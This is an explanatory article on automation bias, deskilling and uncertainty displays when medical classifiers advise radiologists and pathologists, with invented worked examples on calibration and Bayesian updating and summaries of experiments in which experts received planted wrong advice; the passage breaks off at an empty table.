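# Automation bias and deskilling when classifiers advise experts and show their uncertainty

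## What automation bias, deskilling and uncertainty-aware advice are

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through reliance on a system. Both have become concerns in medicine because classifiers now advise radiologists, endoscopists, pathologists and other experts. A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an X-ray image, to one of a fixed list of labels. Its advice can help substantially. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish screening trial of almost 106,000 women in which AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard double reading. But every classifier makes mistakes, and an expert who relies on one may pass its mistakes on to the patient or, over time, become worse at working without it.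 A common proposal is to show the expert how uncertain the advice is.

### One X-ray, five forms of advice

In this invented example, a radiologist opens the chest X-ray of a 71-year-old man with a cough and a mild fever. A hazy patch at the base of his right lung could be pneumonia or atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung that is common in people who have been lying in bed. The two can look much alike on a single film. The hospital's classifier assigns 58% to pneumonia, 34% to atelectasis and 8% to other labels. The software's designers can present this result to her in several ways.

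| Form of advice | What appears on the screen |
|---|---|
| Bare label | Pneumonia |
| Probability | Pneumonia, 58% |
| Set of labels | Pneumonia or atelectasis |
| Abstention | No label: too uncertain |
| Split opinion | Pneumonia 3, atelectasis 2 |

From the bare label alone, the radiologist cannot tell whether the classifier assigned 58% or 99%. The other four outputs are uncertainty-aware, meaning that they show doubt. The 58% is a confidence score, a number or word that expresses how likely the label is to be right. The set of labels is a prediction set, a list that contains the true label at a rate the designers choose in advance. They set the length of the list by testing the method on past cases with known answers. Coverage is the share of cases in which the list contains the true label. Abstention means that the classifier gives no label, here because its confidence fell below the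 70% minimum the designers set. Some hospitals might also adopt deferral, a rule that sends some cases to the human and lets the classifier decide the others. Unlike the other outputs, the split opinion requires readings from five radiologists or five separately trained models.

None of these forms makes the classifier more accurate, but they might help the radiologist towards appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Whether they do is an empirical question, and it is difficult partly because people misuse advice for more than one reason.

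### Automation bias and its two errors

The term "automation bias" comes from research on pilots in the 1990s. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, applied it to errors that arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a pilot reads the computer's message and doesn't check the instruments. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a 1992 simulator study by Mosier's group in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots with the automated checklist, 75% shut down the good engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist.

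Acting on wrong advice is a commission error, and missing a problem because the system did not flag it is an omission error. The radiologist makes a commission error if she reports pneumonia because of a wrong label, and an omission error if she overlooks a small nodule in the other lung because the software left it unmarked. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research programme, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half had a monitoring aid that announced the events, but it stayed silent at six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges could not. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students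 without the aid. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

The same students did better overall than those without the aid, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about six on the twelve where it failed. Relying on a good aid improves results on average, so automation bias is not simply foolish. A person who checks less may see her results improve for a long time before a failure of the aid harms them.

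Jovchevski and colleagues separate two explanations of automation bias in the research literature. One is that people want to save effort, since checking is work and the cue lets them skip it. The other is that people overtrust the system, crediting it with more reliability than it has. Skitka's result fits the first explanation better, at least for students at a simulator who also had a joystick to attend to. The aid was right 94% of the time, but the students guessed 81% or 82%. They underrated the aid and still followed it against gauges that they knew to be perfect.

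Whether showing confidence helps the radiologist depends on why she defers to the classifier. If she overrates it, a figure of 58% might correct her. If she is saving effort, the figure helps only when it prompts her to look again, and on a busy list it may not. Some older work supports showing confidence. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), which concluded that automation bias tends to grow when users get no confidence feedback from one trial to the next. But they also cite a study by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002), who explained to participants why an automated aid might err. Trust in the aid went up, although the participants knew that it had made twice as many errors as they had.

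### Weak and strong bias

Jovchevski and colleagues propose dividing automation bias into weak and strong forms, based on how a person treats contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, the person follows the software's cue, or its absence, without consulting available evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, the person knows the evidence and follows the cue anyway. For example, software might report pneumonia on a man's chest X-ray when his X-ray from last month shows the same hazy patch, which makes a new infection unlikely. A radiologist who accepts the software's report without opening the earlier X-ray shows weak bias. A radiologist who opens it, concludes that the patch is old, and still reports pneumonia because the software did shows strong bias.

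An experiment by Lyell and colleagues (2017), in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system, has been cited as an example of the weak form. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice. The students made more commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed them. The example cited for the strong form is a study by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for a contradictory recommendation. The switch improved the estimate 29 times and made a correct one wrong 38 times. The study reports those 38 cases, about 7% of the assisted estimates, as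 automation bias.

A reviewer of the paper objected that the study did not control for the experts' confidence. An expert who is unsure of her own estimate may be rational to defer to a system she has found reliable. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that overtrust is a mismatch between reliance and what the system can do, so the person's own confidence is irrelevant. They imagine a loan officer who is unsure about an applicant with irregular income and defers to a scoring system, although he knows that its training data contained few such applicants. His self-doubt does not excuse him, because he had a specific reason to distrust the system in that case.

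The loan officer example is convincing, but it supports the argument about the pathologists less than it needs to, because he knew of a relevant defect and nothing indicates that they did. A bad outcome alone also doesn't show that the decision to defer was biased. Evidence of bias would be a pattern of people switching to the system's answer more often than its accuracy warrants, and chance could easily produce a split of 38 harmful switches and 29 helpful ones. A trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), which the same paper describes, provides better support. Among players who had independently judged a partner very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it, while advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Strong bias therefore does seem to exist, though the players were not deciding about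 patients. The AI label may matter less among physicians. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice hurt diagnostic accuracy about equally whether physicians believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

Both forms require that contrary evidence exists and that the person could reasonably have found it. A radiologist with an impossible workload falls outside the concept, as Jovchevski and colleagues note, and so does one who had no contrary evidence to find. Ambiguous films therefore complicate error counts. When the image supports two labels almost equally and there is no earlier film for comparison, a radiologist who follows a wrong label has made an error, but it is hard to say what evidence she ignored.

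Complacency is the concept closest to automation bias. Researchers usually measure it as poorer detection of system malfunctions under automation than under manual control, and in practice it is hard to distinguish from weak automation bias. The two differ mainly in emphasis, with complacency referring to slack monitoring of the system and automation bias to a person's decision on a particular case. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people who have seen an algorithm err may discount or override it even when it outperforms them. Showing a classifier's uncertainty could strengthen this aversion. In a study that counts only how often experts follow wrong advice, the display would then look like a success, because experts who reject all advice never follow a wrong label.

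### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

Automation bias concerns a decision made with the system's advice at hand, while the concern about skill is what happens to the expert over months and years. Medical writers now use two other terms alongside deskilling. Never-skilling is a trainee's failure to acquire a skill because the system did the work. Mis-skilling is learning the system's errors, which *Educational strategies for clinical supervision of artificial intelligence use* describes as the reinforcement of incorrect behaviour through AI errors or bias. For example, if the hospital's classifier tends to label old scars as pneumonia, a trainee who works with it may come to do the same on her own. *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (2025), a short article in The Lancet, uses the same three terms. The literature review *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* adds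 the broader idea of "upskilling inhibition", a reduction in the opportunities to acquire skill. That could also affect an experienced radiologist who loses no skill but stops improving.

Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, proposes a mechanism for deskilling. Doctors store much of what they know as illness scripts, which are mental summaries of how a disease arises and presents. Working out why an X-ray shows pneumonia and not atelectasis builds the script, and repeated practice maintains it. If the classifier distinguishes the two first, the doctor may reach the same diagnosis with much less of that work. Greengrass suspects that the risk is greatest in ambiguous cases because they attract the most support. The paper proposes a design and reports no experiment, so the mechanism is a plausible hypothesis.

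Any loss of skill is probably narrow. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) accept that reliance on AI can erode specific skills but doubt that it affects basic cognitive abilities, which other research has found hard to change. People who train on a cognitive task get better at that task and at little else. On this view, a radiologist might become worse at reading chest films without becoming a worse thinker. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Such fears are weak evidence of loss, but there is little stronger evidence about trainees. According to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, the researchers who raise the concern about medical training concede that they have no direct evidence from it and argue from learning theory and early signs outside the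 clinic.

Automation bias can be measured while the system is in use. An experimenter gives radiologists a wrong label for some films and compares their answers with those they give for the same films unaided. Deskilling becomes visible when the system is off, because until then its correct labels make up for skills the radiologist has lost. Greengrass makes this point about assisted performance in general, noting that good results with the aid can hide poorer results after its withdrawal. To detect a loss, researchers must compare unaided performance before and after a period of use, as one study of colonoscopy in Poland did. Never-skilling is harder still to demonstrate, because trainees have no earlier skill level to compare against, so researchers need a comparable group who trained without the system.

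### Calibration

The probability a classifier displays is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the classifier is right. Of all the cases it labels with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. The table gives invented results for two classifiers that each labelled 300 films as pneumonia.

| Confidence shown | Films | Correct, classifier A | Correct, classifier B |
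|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 72 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 58 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 47 |

Classifier A is calibrated, but classifier B is overconfident, especially when its stated confidence is highest, which is when a busy radiologist is least likely to check. She would have trouble noticing, because classifier B gets about seven out of ten films marked 90% right where she expects nine, and she may not learn the true diagnosis for weeks, if at all. Sánchez gives a real case of a weak system that went unnoticed in routine use. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. A check against 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, and they can't judge an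 error rate from a single patient.

Calibration is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. If 30% of the films in a hospital show pneumonia, a program that outputs 30% for every film is perfectly calibrated but useless. A classifier can also be calibrated overall but not within groups of films. Suppose that of the 100 films on which classifier A showed 70%, 60 were straightforward and 40 came from patients with complicated histories. If it was right on 54 of the straightforward films (90%) and 16 of the complicated ones (40%), it was right on 70 overall, but the 70% it showed was wrong for both groups.

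Studies usually count an answer as "correct" if it matches a reference standard, which is often the pooled opinion of a panel of experts. This is mostly harmless when the diagnosis is a broken bone. But if three of five panellists diagnosed a hazy patch as pneumonia, the "correct" answer is the majority's, and a radiologist who sided with the minority may have been right about the patient.

### Doubt about the case and doubt about the classifier

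The 58% on the radiologist's screen could reflect either of two kinds of uncertainty. The uncertainty is aleatoric if the film itself doesn't contain enough information to separate pneumonia from atelectasis. More training wouldn't help then, but a second view, a CT scan or a blood test might. The uncertainty is epistemic if the classifier had too few similar films to learn from, because the patient has an unusual chest or the hospital has a new type of scanner. More training data would reduce this kind. The radiologist has reason to order another test in the first case, but in the second she has reason to set the classifier aside and rely on her own reading, since the film may be clear to her.

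She cannot tell from a single probability which she is dealing with, but comparing several models can give a hint. Suppose that five models, each trained on a different sample of films, assign 55, 57, 58, 59 and 61% to pneumonia. Their estimates are similar and all near the middle, so the uncertainty probably comes from an ambiguous film. Now suppose that they assign 95, 20, 88, 35 and 52%. The average is 58% in both cases, but here the models have learned different things about films of this kind, which suggests that the training data did not establish how to classify them. This method can miss errors when all the models learned from the same hospital's films, because they share the gaps in that hospital's data and can give the same wrong answer.

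A borderline case, such as the 71-year-old man's, is one in which two or more labels have nearly equal support or competent experts disagree. A complex case depends on many interacting findings or on information that the classifier does not receive. For example, another patient's film shows a dense patch that looks like textbook pneumonia, and the classifier assigns pneumonia 94%. However, her records show radiotherapy to that side of the chest two years ago, and an earlier film shows the same patch, so an old radiation scar is the more likely explanation.

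In the woman's case, the classifier may have calculated the 94% as designed. A typical classifier computes a score for each label on its list and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If the image resembles the pneumonia films in its training data far more than the others, pneumonia gets a high percentage. If "radiation scar" is not on the list, its share went to other labels. The 94% also leaves out the woman's radiotherapy, which was never an input but which the radiologist has to consider when deciding about the patient.

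The uncertainty-aware forms therefore protect the radiologist unevenly. On the man's film, each of them would show doubt. On the woman's film, the probability is high, the prediction set probably shrinks to the single label "pneumonia", and the 70% rule does not trigger abstention. Five models trained on similar images may well agree. Greengrass warns that a confidence display may reassure rather than calibrate when it does not reflect missing data, as one would expect in the complex case. A radiologist who has learned to look hard whenever the system shows doubt may also have learned to relax when it shows none. A study that reports one average over all its films can therefore hide a benefit on the borderline films and a harm on the complex ones.

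### The two questions

Showing uncertainty could affect over-reliance and skill differently. A well-calibrated probability might lead the radiologist to check the right films and so make fewer commission errors, while she gets less and less practice on the films with a high probability. When the classifier abstains, she gets no help with that case, but reading the film by herself gives her the practice she needs to maintain her skill.

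## How an expert should combine a probability with their own judgement

A radiologist reads a film and puts the chance of pneumonia at 10%. The classifier then shows 50%. There is a definite rule for how much the classifier's figure should change her estimate, but it depends on how much of the classifier's evidence she had already used, which the screen doesn't show.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) model how an expert should combine a probability with their own judgement, and how people get this wrong. They built the model to interpret an experiment with 227 radiologists, but it applies to any expert who receives a probability.

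### The updating equation

The model works with odds, meaning the probability that the patient has the disease divided by the probability that he doesn't. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, and 50% corresponds to odds of 1. The expert's odds after seeing the AI output are given by:

log(new odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI output) + d × log(odds from her own evidence)

A radiologist's own evidence is everything she has apart from the AI output, including the X-ray, the patient's records and her knowledge of how common the disease is. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the classifier's evidence. It is how often the classifier gives a particular output among patients with the disease, divided by how often it gives that output among patients without it. If an output of 50% is four times as common among patients with pneumonia as among those without it, the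 ratio is 4. A ratio of 1 provides no information about whether the patient has the disease, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it.

The weights b and d describe how the person uses the evidence. When both weights are 1, she multiplies her own odds by the likelihood ratio, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. This is Bayes' rule if the ratio is correct. A weight below 1 makes the evidence count for less. At b = 0.5, for example, a ratio of 4 has the effect of a ratio of 2, its square root.

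Agarwal and colleagues name three errors. Automation bias, in their sense, means that b is greater than d, so the expert gives the AI output too much weight relative to her own evidence. Automation neglect means that b is smaller than d. Signal dependence neglect means that she uses the likelihood ratio that holds among all patients, when she should use the one that holds among patients who look the same to her. A radiologist and a classifier look at the same film, so she has already taken into account much of what the classifier detects. If she uses the ratio for all patients, she treats the classifier as if it had examined something she hadn't seen.

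Treating a patient who doesn't have pneumonia is a false positive, and leaving a patient with pneumonia untreated is a false negative. She should treat when her odds of pneumonia exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. If a missed pneumonia is three times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, she should treat at odds above 1/3, which is a probability above 25%. An error in her estimate affects the patient only if it moves the estimate across that threshold.

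Automation bias in this model differs from the behaviour that Mosier and Skitka studied. The weights b and d describe how a person combines evidence she already has. A radiologist who accepts the label "pneumonia" without opening last month's film shows automation bias in the behavioural sense, but her b may equal her d because the unopened film isn't part of her evidence. An expert whose b equals her d can also follow bad advice if she gets the likelihood ratio wrong.

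The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, whom Agarwal and colleagues cite for the term, describe an operator who fails to react to a danger because the computer raised no alarm (*Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*). They warn that calling such failures "over-reliance" can mislead people about the causes, and so lead to training or procedures that don't address some of them. A radiologist who skips the earlier film needs time or a reason to open it, but that may not help one who has already looked at everything and counts the same evidence twice.

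### A worked example

In this invented example, a hospital has records of 10,000 patients who had a chest X-ray, and 2,000 of them (20%) had pneumonia. The radiologist would have given 1,000 of these patients a 10% chance of pneumonia. She was right about them as a group, since 100 of the 1,000 had it. The table shows how often the classifier gave a probability of 50%.

| Patients | Output of 50% among those with pneumonia | Output of 50% among those without | Likelihood ratio |
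|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 400 of 2,000 (20%) | 400 of 8,000 (5%) | 4 |
| The 1,000 she put at 10% | 15 of 100 (15%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 1.5 |

The classifier is calibrated at 50%, because 400 of the 800 patients with that output had pneumonia. But among the patients to whom the expert had given a 10% chance of pneumonia, only 15 of the 105 with a 50% output had it (14%). The ratio is smaller in her group because the classifier responds to the same hazy patches that she had already examined and mostly attributed to something else.

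The equation gives the same answer. Her 10% is odds of 1/9, and multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 1/6, or a probability of 14%. That is below the 25% threshold, so she should not treat. If she assumes the classifier's evidence is independent of her own, she multiplies by 4 instead, gets odds of 4/9, or 31%, and mistakenly treats. Averaging 10% and 50% gives 30% and leads to the same mistake.

The next table shows what different ways of combining the two opinions do to this patient, with d at 1 throughout.

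| How she uses the output | Her odds multiply by | Estimate | Treats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1 | 10% | No |
| Counts only the new evidence, in full | 1.5 | 14% | No |
| Counts only the new evidence, with b = 0.5 | 1.2 | 12% | No |
| Counts only the new evidence, with b = 3 | 3.4 | 27% | Yes |
| Counts all of it as new, in full | 4 | 31% | Yes |
| Counts all of it as new, with b = 0.5 | 2 | 18% | No |

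By the model's definition, the radiologist who reached 31% has no automation bias, because she gives the classifier's output and her own evidence equal weight. An observer would probably still say she relied on the classifier too much.

The example also shows that an output of 50% is evidence for pneumonia. Only one patient in five has pneumonia, so 50% means that something in the film raises the chance well above the usual level. A busy radiologist could easily misread it as "no idea", because 50% is the most uncertain output when there are two labels. If she treats the output as independent evidence, only an output equal to the 20% base rate leaves her estimate unchanged. Even an output of 30% would raise her estimate from 10% to 16%.

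Whether an output of 50% should raise her estimate depends on how often the classifier gives that output to patients with and without pneumonia among those she puts at 10%. If it gives 80% or more to most of the pneumonias in this group, an output of 50% might appear for only 8 of the 100 patients with pneumonia and still for 90 of the 900 without. That output would then be 0.8 times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without, so her estimate should fall to 8%. Agarwal and colleagues report that radiologists in their experiment, when shown AI outputs between 20% and 60%, on average raised their estimates where a Bayesian would have lowered them.

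The gap can be much wider in a complex case, such as that of the woman whose old radiation scar the classifier labelled as pneumonia with 94% confidence. Suppose the radiologist, who knows the patient's history, puts the probability of pneumonia at 5%. The classifier would probably show about 94% for such a film whether or not the patient also had pneumonia, so the likelihood ratio among such patients is close to 1 and the radiologist's estimate should stay close to 5%. If the radiologist counts the 94% as independent evidence, against a base rate of 20%, she multiplies her odds by about 63 and ends at 77%.

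### When extra advice does harm

A Bayesian expert with correct beliefs about the classifier never does worse on average for seeing its output. She can ignore the output and decide as before, so she changes her decision only when the new evidence makes a different one better.

The 1,000 patients to whom the radiologist gave a 10% chance of pneumonia illustrate this. Suppose an unnecessary treatment counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed pneumonia as 3. For the 105 patients with an output of 50%, treating nobody causes 45 units of harm and treating everybody causes 90, so the Bayesian treats nobody, as she would have alone. Suppose the classifier showed 90% for another 50 of the 1,000 patients, 30 with pneumonia and 20 without. She now treats them all, which causes 20 units of harm instead of the 90 if she had treated none of them, as she would have alone. The advice therefore reduces harm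 by 70 units in this group and changes nothing in the other. Following it will still turn out worse for some individual patients, and the guarantee doesn't cover any skill she may lose by having the advice every day.

A radiologist who counts the classifier's evidence as independent also reduces the loss by 70 on the outputs of 90%. But she treats the 105 patients with an output of 50% as well, which raises the loss for that group from 45 to 90. Her total loss across the two groups is still 25 lower, so her average doesn't show the harm done where the classifier was unsure.

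Automation neglect alone does no harm in this model, as long as d is 1. An expert with b below 1 moves her estimate in the right direction but not far enough. If that partial move takes her across the treatment line, the full move would have too, so she only changes decisions that a Bayesian would also have changed. At worst, she keeps the decision she would have made alone. An expert with b above 1 can overshoot, as the radiologist in the table did when she reached 27% on evidence that justified 14%.

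The condition on d fails if seeing the AI output leads the expert to discount her own evidence. d then falls below 1, and her estimate drifts towards 50% even when the output contains nothing new. Agarwal and colleagues estimated d at 0.88 for their radiologists and treat this as close to 1. With that weight, an estimate of 23% becomes 26% on no new evidence, which crosses the 25% line. Such a small drift can change the decision only for patients already near the line, so the approximation seems reasonable for most patients and less so for borderline ones.

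Agarwal and colleagues prove that signal dependence neglect can do harm whatever the weights, as long as both are above zero. For example, a ratio of 0.8 should lower an expert's estimate, but an expert who believes the ratio is 4 will raise it. Giving the output less weight makes the increase smaller but cannot turn it into a decrease.

The errors can also partly cancel out. Agarwal and colleagues found that a b of 0.26, combined with signal dependence neglect, best described their radiologists. In the worked example, a radiologist with their estimated weights would go from 10% to 17%, close to the correct 14%, and would not treat. If her hospital persuaded her to give the classifier full weight but she still counted shared evidence as new, she would end above 30% and treat. Training that only raises experts' trust in an accurate classifier could therefore make some decisions worse.

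How to correct the double counting is less clear. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a wrong idea of what the classifier does. If they had the wrong idea, a better explanation of the classifier might help. But the experimenters had already told them that it used only the X-ray, so that fact alone was evidently not enough.

### Calibration that takes account of the expert

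The radiologist can't work out the correct likelihood ratio from memory. She would need a long record of patients to whom she had given a 10% probability, with the AI output and the true diagnosis for each. Calibration doesn't give her this ratio, because it averages over all patients with the same output, whatever probability she gave them.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, show that this averaging can make good decisions almost impossible to find. They assume that if a rational expert would treat a patient at given levels of confidence, her own and the classifier's, she would also treat when either level is higher. They prove that deciding this way can be worse than using a rule that breaks this pattern, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated and the disease is more common where the expert is more confident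 of it. The following table illustrates the small example in their proof with invented numbers. Each cell shows how many of 100 patients have the disease.

| Radiologist's own confidence in the disease | Classifier shows 30% | Classifier shows 40% | Classifier shows 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | no patients | no patients |
| Medium | 10 | 70 | no patients |
| High | 70 | 10 | 70 |

The classifier is calibrated. For example, 80 of the 200 patients it puts at 40% have the disease. The radiologist's confidence is informative too, as the disease rate is 10%, 40% and 50% at low, medium and high confidence. If she treats above 25%, the best policy is to treat the three groups in which 70 of 100 patients are ill and leave the three in which 10 of 100 are. Among the patients at 40%, however, this means treating the medium-confidence group and leaving the high-confidence group, which the simple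 rule does not allow. The best she can do under that rule is to treat both groups. Her total loss is then 240 instead of 180, again counting 3 for a missed disease and 1 for an unnecessary treatment.

This result is compatible with the guarantee for Bayesians, because a Bayesian who knew the table would use the strange policy and lose nothing. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue that a real expert is unlikely to discover that policy, because she would have to trust a higher number less. They acknowledge that the example in the proof is highly stylised, but one such reversal is enough to make every simple rule inferior.

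Their remedy is to require human-alignment, which means that the disease is never less common among patients for whom the expert's confidence and the classifier's are both the same or higher. A classifier that is also calibrated has human-aligned calibration. Under perfect alignment, one of the simple rules is always the best possible policy. If alignment is imperfect, but the disease rate drops by at most α where it should hold steady or rise, leaving out a small share of cases, the best simple rule falls short of the best possible policy by at most α × (harm from a missed disease + 1.5 × harm from an unnecessary treatment) per patient.

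One way to achieve it is to calibrate the classifier separately at each level of the expert's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the table, the system would show 70% instead of 40% when the radiologist has medium confidence, and 10% when she has high confidence. In the worked example, it would show 14% instead of 50%. The system therefore needs her opinion before it can display a figure, and its designers need enough past cases at each level of her confidence.

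The displayed 14% already includes the radiologist's own judgement, so she should adopt it as it stands. If she treats it as a separate second opinion and combines it with her 10%, she counts her own evidence twice and ends at 7%. Her part is to supply a careful first estimate, and the system does the combining.

The evidence that alignment improves decisions is modest so far. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people in the United States, who dated paintings, spotted sarcasm, recognised cities and guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. On all four tasks, people's confidence rose with the classifier's, as the simple rule predicts. The classifier was close to aligned only on the city task, which was also the only one where people with advice outperformed the classifier alone. However, the tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers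 urge caution about their conclusions.

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested this idea by having 703 people play a card game. In each round, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. The player then saw a calibrated AI confidence and could revise the guess. The experimenters varied alignment by biasing which cards the players saw. When the first guess was not the best one for the pile, players in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group.

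These groups had seen differently biased cards, so we can't confidently attribute the whole difference to alignment. A cleaner comparison kept the bias in the cards the same and recalibrated only the AI confidence, using data from 302 other players. The recalibration cut the largest reversal from 20 percentage points to 12, but it improved the final guesses by only about 2 points. The statistical evidence for that improvement was weak in rounds with a poor first guess. The experimenters suggest that finer recalibration or more data would increase the effect, which is plausible but untested. A hospital would also struggle to collect that much data on each radiologist's confidence.

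Alignment may be more useful to an expert who works with the same classifier for a long time. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, study how fast a decision-maker can learn the best policy from experience. If a doctor has three levels of confidence that a patient is ill and the AI has 100 possible outputs, she faces up to 300 combinations, and in the worst case she must learn the best decision for each one separately. Under perfect alignment, she needs only three cut-offs, one for each level of confidence, and she treats the patient when the AI output exceeds the cut-off for her level. The cut-off is lower when she is more confident that the patient is ill.

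The extra loss from learning is the total loss over T cases minus the loss of someone who knew the best policy from the start. Apart from constant factors, it grows at least as fast as √(300T) in the worst case without alignment, and no faster than √(3T log T) with it. In tests on data from two earlier studies with human participants, a learning program that assumed perfect alignment could do better than one that didn't, even when the assumption was only roughly true. The proofs require that the learner finds out the right answer after every decision, but a radiologist often doesn't.

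## Experiments in which experts receive wrong advice

In the usual experiment on automation bias, experts judge cases with known answers, once alone and once with a classifier's advice, which is wrong for some cases. The experimenters either plant the errors or pick cases on which a real classifier failed. They then look for judgements that were right without the advice and wrong with it.

### How the experiments count bias

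The result depends heavily on what the researchers count. In this invented example, a radiologist reads 500 films, and the classifier mislabels 100 of them. Alone, she gets 70 of those 100 right. With the advice she gets 50 right, because she misses 25 that she got right alone and gets 5 right that she missed alone. Of her 50 wrong answers, 45 match the classifier's label.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
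|---|---|---|
| Commission errors | Answers that match the wrong label, out of 100 | 45% |
| Switches from right to wrong, where a switch was possible | 25 of the 70 she had right | 36% |
| Switches from right to wrong, among all films | 25 of 500 | 5% |
| Loss of accuracy | 70% minus 50% | 20 points |
| Odds ratio for an error | (50/50) ÷ (30/70) | 2.3 |

The 45% includes films that she would have misread in the same way without advice. The 5% is low because the total includes 400 films on which the advice was right and could not mislead her. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of an error with and without the advice, makes the effect look larger than the rise in her error rate from 30% to 50% does.

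Published rates differ for the same reasons. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis of the pathology experiment in which 28 experts made 38 harmful switches. Its rate of 7% is those switches divided by all 560 assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammography study, led by Filippo Pesapane, in which the experimenters altered 30% of a classifier's recommendations by one category. Six radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of the 180 readings in which they saw it before deciding, a rate of 36.1%. Because this rate counts only readings with altered advice, the two figures can't be used to compare how biased radiologists and pathologists are.

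Pesapane's team also tested heatmaps, coloured overlays marking the areas of an image that most influenced the classifier. The radiologists followed the altered advice in 32 of 180 readings with a heatmap and 65 of 180 without one. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 0.38, but the team's statistical model, which adjusts for other differences, gives 0.56.

Switches are also hard to interpret because people don't always give the same answer twice. The pathology experiment counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one type of DNA test needs at least that share. A pathologist who looks at the same image two weeks later may well move from 24% to 27% without any advice. Some of the 38 harmful switches could be ordinary inconsistency. It is unclear how many, because the experiment had no group that judged the images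 twice without advice.

### Wrong categories for mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category. BI-RADS is a standard scale that guides follow-up care. For a completed reading, it runs from 1 (nothing to report) to 5 (highly suggestive of cancer). For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category suggested by what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct category. Its group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study.

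| Experience | Radiologists | Correct under right advice | Correct under wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong advice, inexperienced readers got an average of 2.4 right and very experienced readers 5.5. When the advice was right, the three experience groups were within three percentage points of each other, so the difference in skill showed only when the system was wrong. Inexperienced readers were also the most easily drawn towards a category that was too high, with an average score for this bias of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

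The 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists combines the benefit of right advice, the harm of wrong advice and any difference in difficulty between the two sets of mammograms. These effects can't be separated because none of the radiologists read the mammograms without advice. The researchers acknowledged this limitation, Diagnostic Imaging reports. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got 55% of both sets right without advice, right advice added about 25 points and wrong advice took away about 35.

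*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) shows that difficulty can matter a lot. The researchers recruited 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-ray images and in Britain sometimes report on them. Each participant judged whether three examinations of an arm or hand, drawn at random from 21, showed any abnormality. They answered first alone, then with a heatmap, and finally with the classifier's answer and its percentage confidence. The experiment used a real classifier that had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

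| Classifier's answer | Correct before advice | Correct after all advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
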